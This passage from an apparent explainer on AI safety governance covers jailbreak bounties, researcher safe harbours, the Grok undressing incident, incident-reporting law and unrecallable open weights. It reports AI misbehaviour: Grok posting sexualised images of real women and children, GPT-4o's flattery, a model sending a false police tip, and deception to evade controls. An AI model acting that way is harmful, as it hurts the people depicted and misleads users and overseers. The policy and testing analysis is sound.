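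Companies have since offered prizes mainly for universal jailbreaks. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one that got past a new set of classifiers, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. In February 2025 it let the public attack an improved version for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. That September OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose single jailbreak got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several jailbreaks. Entrants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

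In one Anthropic trial, attackers tried for thousands of hours without a success, but in the other, a different group broke a later version within days. A clean result therefore does not show that an approach is unbreakable. The prizes may also be too small to attract the best attackers. FAR.AI spent $14,200 on the two best-defended models without success, and an attacker who expected to spend that much would need a better than even chance of winning a $25,000 prize to break even.

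The bank could run a small scheme on its sealed copy with invented customers, and base the payments on how much an attacker could have stolen. An attacker could repeat a trick that yields $2,000 each time, so finding it is worth much more than $2,000 to the bank.

Many useful reports come from uninvited researchers, such as Aim Labs, which found EchoLeak. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which researchers have to do to test them. A company may close their accounts, and in the United States they may also fear a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that developers should run disclosure schemes covering a wide range of flaws, with a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules.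 They also proposed a standard report form and a shared system for passing reports to every affected developer, since a flaw in one model often exists in others.

A company that wants to hear about its faults can easily offer a safe harbour. But it binds only that company, and it can't authorise a researcher to harm other people or break the criminal law. A confidentiality agreement can also stop her from telling the public about a fault the company hasn't fixed. The bank could publish a single page with the tests it permits, a promise not to sue, and a date after which the researcher may publish.

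### Grok and the undressing of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, the social network that xAI then owned. Users could reply to a photograph and ask the account to alter it. In late December 2025 they began asking it to undress women and children, and the account posted the results publicly.

Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The New York Times had two AI models sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

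The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included people in swimwear, and put the share at 65%. In a random sample of 20,000 images, it found 101 sexualised images of children, or about 1 in 200. That scales up to about 23,000 images, with a plausible range of 19,000 to 28,000 because of chance variation in the sample. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, but the true number could be lower. Random sampling worked here, unlike at the bank, because the failure was so common.

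On 8 January X limited the tool's image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* recounts that on 14 January X said it had taken technical measures against editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters later found Grok still made sexualised images after being told that the people shown had not consented.

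A tester could have found this before release without special skill, by posting a photograph of a consenting adult colleague and typing the kind of request that later produced millions of images. Apps that undress people in photographs were already notorious, so the threat was easy to anticipate. The tester would have needed to try the whole product, since the public replies on X did much to spread the harm. Testers must not create sexual images of children, even to prove a point, because possessing them is a crime in the UK even when they are artificial. But a tester could have disconnected the image generator and checked whether Grok would have passed such a request on to it.

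Such a test helps only if the company regards the result as a failure. Musk's own picture suggests that xAI may have thought of bikini edits as a joke, in which case the company might have released the tool even if testers had reported the behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act is supposed to prevent this by requiring very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Vergnolle points out that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports.

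Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened an investigation into images that Grok had posted over nine days. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records Ofcom's plan for its researchers to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had made no provisional finding.

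British law is also stronger on the platforms where the images spread than on the tools that make them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that a picture a chatbot creates for one user, without searching the internet, is generally outside the act unless it is pornographic or the user can share it with others on the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok app for creating illegal images. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make such images without consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

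### The duty to report serious incidents

A developer that finds a serious failure after release may have to tell the authorities. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the EU's AI Office. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

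| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

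The California definition is narrow. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

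Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Grok's images would meet that definition. The European definition is wider because it includes serious breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and there is a good argument that the Grok images qualified. xAI had signed the Code's chapter on safety, which contains the deadlines. GPT-4o's flattery would qualify only if someone could trace a serious harm to it, and a developer rarely learns what a user did after closing the chat.

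A deadline also has no effect until the developer notices the incident. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. The public may not see the reports either, because California exempts them from its public records law. The state's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymous. Neither law would require the invented bank to report its wrong refunds, because the bank did not develop the model.

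### Why nobody can recall published weights

Reporting an incident helps most when someone can still stop the harm. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, and X could restrict Grok overnight, because each company ran the system on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, gives up that control. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model on their own computer and pass the copy on.

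In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta's requests to remove copies did not undo the leak.

Most of the methods described above stop working on such copies. The developer can't see the conversations, so it can't monitor or replay them, and it can't close an abuser's account. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch, and users who want the harmful behaviour will keep the old one. They can also remove its safeguards by retraining it.

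Testing a published model is still worthwhile. Testers can warn businesses that use the model about flaws they find, and companies that host it can add their own filters. But tests that could change the developer's decision to publish have to come before publication, and they should include attacks that retrain the model. A developer can also offer a model on its own servers for some months and learn from real use before deciding whether to publish the weights.

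The permanence of a published model has one advantage for a careful user. If the bank ran the model on its own machines, no supplier could change it, so a test result from March would still describe the same model in September, though only the bank could fix any flaws.
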